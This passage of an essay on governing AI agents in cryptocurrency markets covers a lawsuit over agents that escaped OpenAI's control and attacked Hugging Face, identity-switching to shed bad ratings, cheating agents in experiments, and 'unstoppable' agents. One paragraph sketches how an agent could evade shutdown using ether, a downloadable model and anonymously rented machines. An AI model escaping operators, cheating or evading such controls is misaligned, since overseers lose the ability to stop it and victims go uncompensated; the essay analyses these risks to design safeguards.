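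Bonta also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Someone has to decide what counts as a violation before a program can calculate the total. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents once per defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. It would be $3.5 million if the court counted the 700 attacking agents the same way.

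Hugging Face might receive none of this even if Bonta wins. Civil penalties go to public funds, and the restitution he seeks covers money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, which may not include a victim's repair costs. But his office has powers that no bond contract has. It subpoenaed OpenAI, and Bonta says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators.

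### An agent under a new name

Ethereum does not identify the owners of validators and has little need to, because each new validator requires a deposit of 32 ether. It also penalises an owner if copies of the same validator sign contradictory messages. By contrast, operators routinely copy AI agents, and giving a copy a new name costs almost nothing.

ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard also called *Trustless Agents*, tries to give agents lasting identities. It defines public registries that hold descriptions of agents and evidence about their past work, so that customers can choose agents they don't already know. Allen and colleagues object that putting a description on a blockchain does not make it accurate. Reputation systems also favour established agents, and if an agent leaks private data, people may never trace the leak to it. They add that such systems often become practical only by relying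 on a trusted authority, which undermines the claim to be trustless.

Reliable figures on how many working agents use ERC-8004 are hard to find. A large number of registrations would be weak evidence of adoption, since one operator could register thousands of agents and use none of them. Allen and colleagues judge that the integration of AI and cryptocurrency technology is still at a very early stage.

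An operator can escape an agent's bad record by giving the agent a new identity, losing only the extra income the old one would have earned. Suppose a well-rated agent earns $200 a month more than a newcomer, and a newcomer needs three months to catch up. Switching identities then costs about $600, so a bad rating will not deter an operator who can make $5,000 by cheating. Xu proposes "negative credentials", permanent marks that record an agent's misbehaviour. But an agent that can create its own identity could abandon the mark along with the old identity.

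Identifying the software is more promising. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that can certify which program it is running. Allen and colleagues describe a scheme in which a language model running inside such an environment audits an agent's private code and ties the result to the version it audited. A customer could then verify that the agent on offer is the version that passed, which would expose an operator who had switched the software behind a well-rated name.

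The certificate would not identify who has to pay for harm, because a thousand people can run the same program. It would also be an imperfect guide to behaviour. In Vaid's experiments, agents running on the same models sometimes cheated and sometimes did not, depending in large part on what they had seen other agents do.

A record or a ban is therefore much more effective if it applies to the operator rather than the agent. Ruan's design, in which every agent has a human owner, would allow this. But somebody has to check who the owners are, as banks do with their customers, and an owner can still hide behind a shell company.

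### When there is nobody to call

Allen and colleagues, many of them at the cryptocurrency research initiative IC3, warn about "unstoppable autonomous agents", AI agents that nobody can shut down and that may hold their own cryptocurrency and online accounts. Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape its operator's control and copy itself. On a decentralised network, there may be no one with the authority or the ability to stop it. Marino (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, had already argued that access to cryptocurrency creates new kinds of harm through agents' autonomy, anonymity and automatic execution.

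An agent with its own wallet still depends on computers, which a hosting company can switch off, and on an AI model, which the developer may be able to withdraw. Allen and colleagues note that the new payment systems for agents mostly use stablecoins, which the issuers can freeze. In the studies they cite, models could copy themselves on one machine but could not complete the whole process on outside computers, partly because of identity checks. Models have improved quickly, so those results may not hold for long. An agent that kept its money in ether and ran a freely downloadable model on machines rented anonymously would already avoid several of these controls.

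Xu proposes that agents buy computing power and electricity with their own earnings, so that they could run without human money. Xu argues that this would turn agents from tools into economic peers. It would also remove the paying customer whom a hosting company could contact or a victim could sue. Such an agent could still post a bond, but nobody would owe the victim anything beyond it, and nobody would have a financial reason to repair the agent.

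AI agents could also widen the legal gap. Allen and colleagues explain that US financial regulation has mostly applied to businesses where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it with other agents may never use such a business. If no human directs its payments, it is unclear whom a regulator could hold responsible as the operator.

Others think blockchain technology can help restrain rogue agents. *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026) describes "proof of control", a project led by Tricia Wang of the Advanced AI Society. Agents would have to prove they had authority for an action, and they could not falsify their logs. Wang argues that people cannot approve trillions of transactions, and that the public should not have to trust AI companies or a few outside evaluators to contain agents. The Linux Foundation, which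 supports open-source software, hosts the first version of the group's standard.

Tamper-proof logs would have helped METR's investigators. Allen and colleagues also recommend controls that act before or during a harmful event, including spending caps and circuit breakers that suspend an agent when its spending looks abnormal. A bad rating comes too late to protect the first victim, but capping a wallet at $1,000 a day limits the first day's loss to $1,000.

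These controls work only if the agent has to go through them. An agent with full control of an ordinary address can ignore a cap written into another wallet, and an agent that breaks into a system is unlikely to present credentials. An agent can also do harm while acting within its authority, as in the earlier database example, where it had permission to edit the table from which it deleted too many rows. Still, if marketplaces and hosting companies refused agents without proof of control, a rogue agent would have fewer places to earn and spend money.

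### More cases than people can read

AI agents can search for loopholes with little effort, harm people who signed no contract, and switch names easily. These abilities mainly weaken encoded rules, because a judge can consider an unforeseen trick, hear a victim from outside the contract, and look for the owner behind a name. Agents without owners weaken courts as well, because a judge has nobody to order to pay. The speed and volume of agents' actions are the main threat to human judgment.

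The size of that threat depends on what people have to review. Suppose a million agents each make 1,000 payments a day, for a total of a billion. If a person spent one minute approving each payment, the work would require about two million full-time workers. Wang and Xu are right that nobody can oversee agents that way. But if one payment in a million leads to a dispute, people would have to hear only 1,000 disputes a day. At five hours per dispute and $50 an hour, the hearings would cost $250,000 a day, or a fortieth of a cent per payment. A small levy on each payment could cover that, so a customer who lost $30 could get a hearing without having to pay $250 for it.

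This works only if victims or monitors notice the harm. The attack on Hugging Face continued for days, whereas blockchain keyholders have typically contained an attack within about half an hour of someone raising the alarm, so speed alone does not explain why nobody stopped the Hugging Face attack sooner. Bonta blames inadequate monitoring, and picking out 700 agents among tens of thousands would be difficult without software. People will need AI monitors to choose what to show them, and those monitors may miss the same things as the agents they watch.

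A shared fault could also produce 100,000 claims in an afternoon. Reviewers would need 100 days to hear them individually at 1,000 a day. But claims with the same cause are often alike, and in Kaplow's comparison, a rule is cheaper than case-by-case judgment when cases are alike. People could decide a few claims carefully, and a program could apply the decision to the rest. Someone would have to check a sample to confirm that the claims were alike, and a customer whose case was different would need a way to say so.
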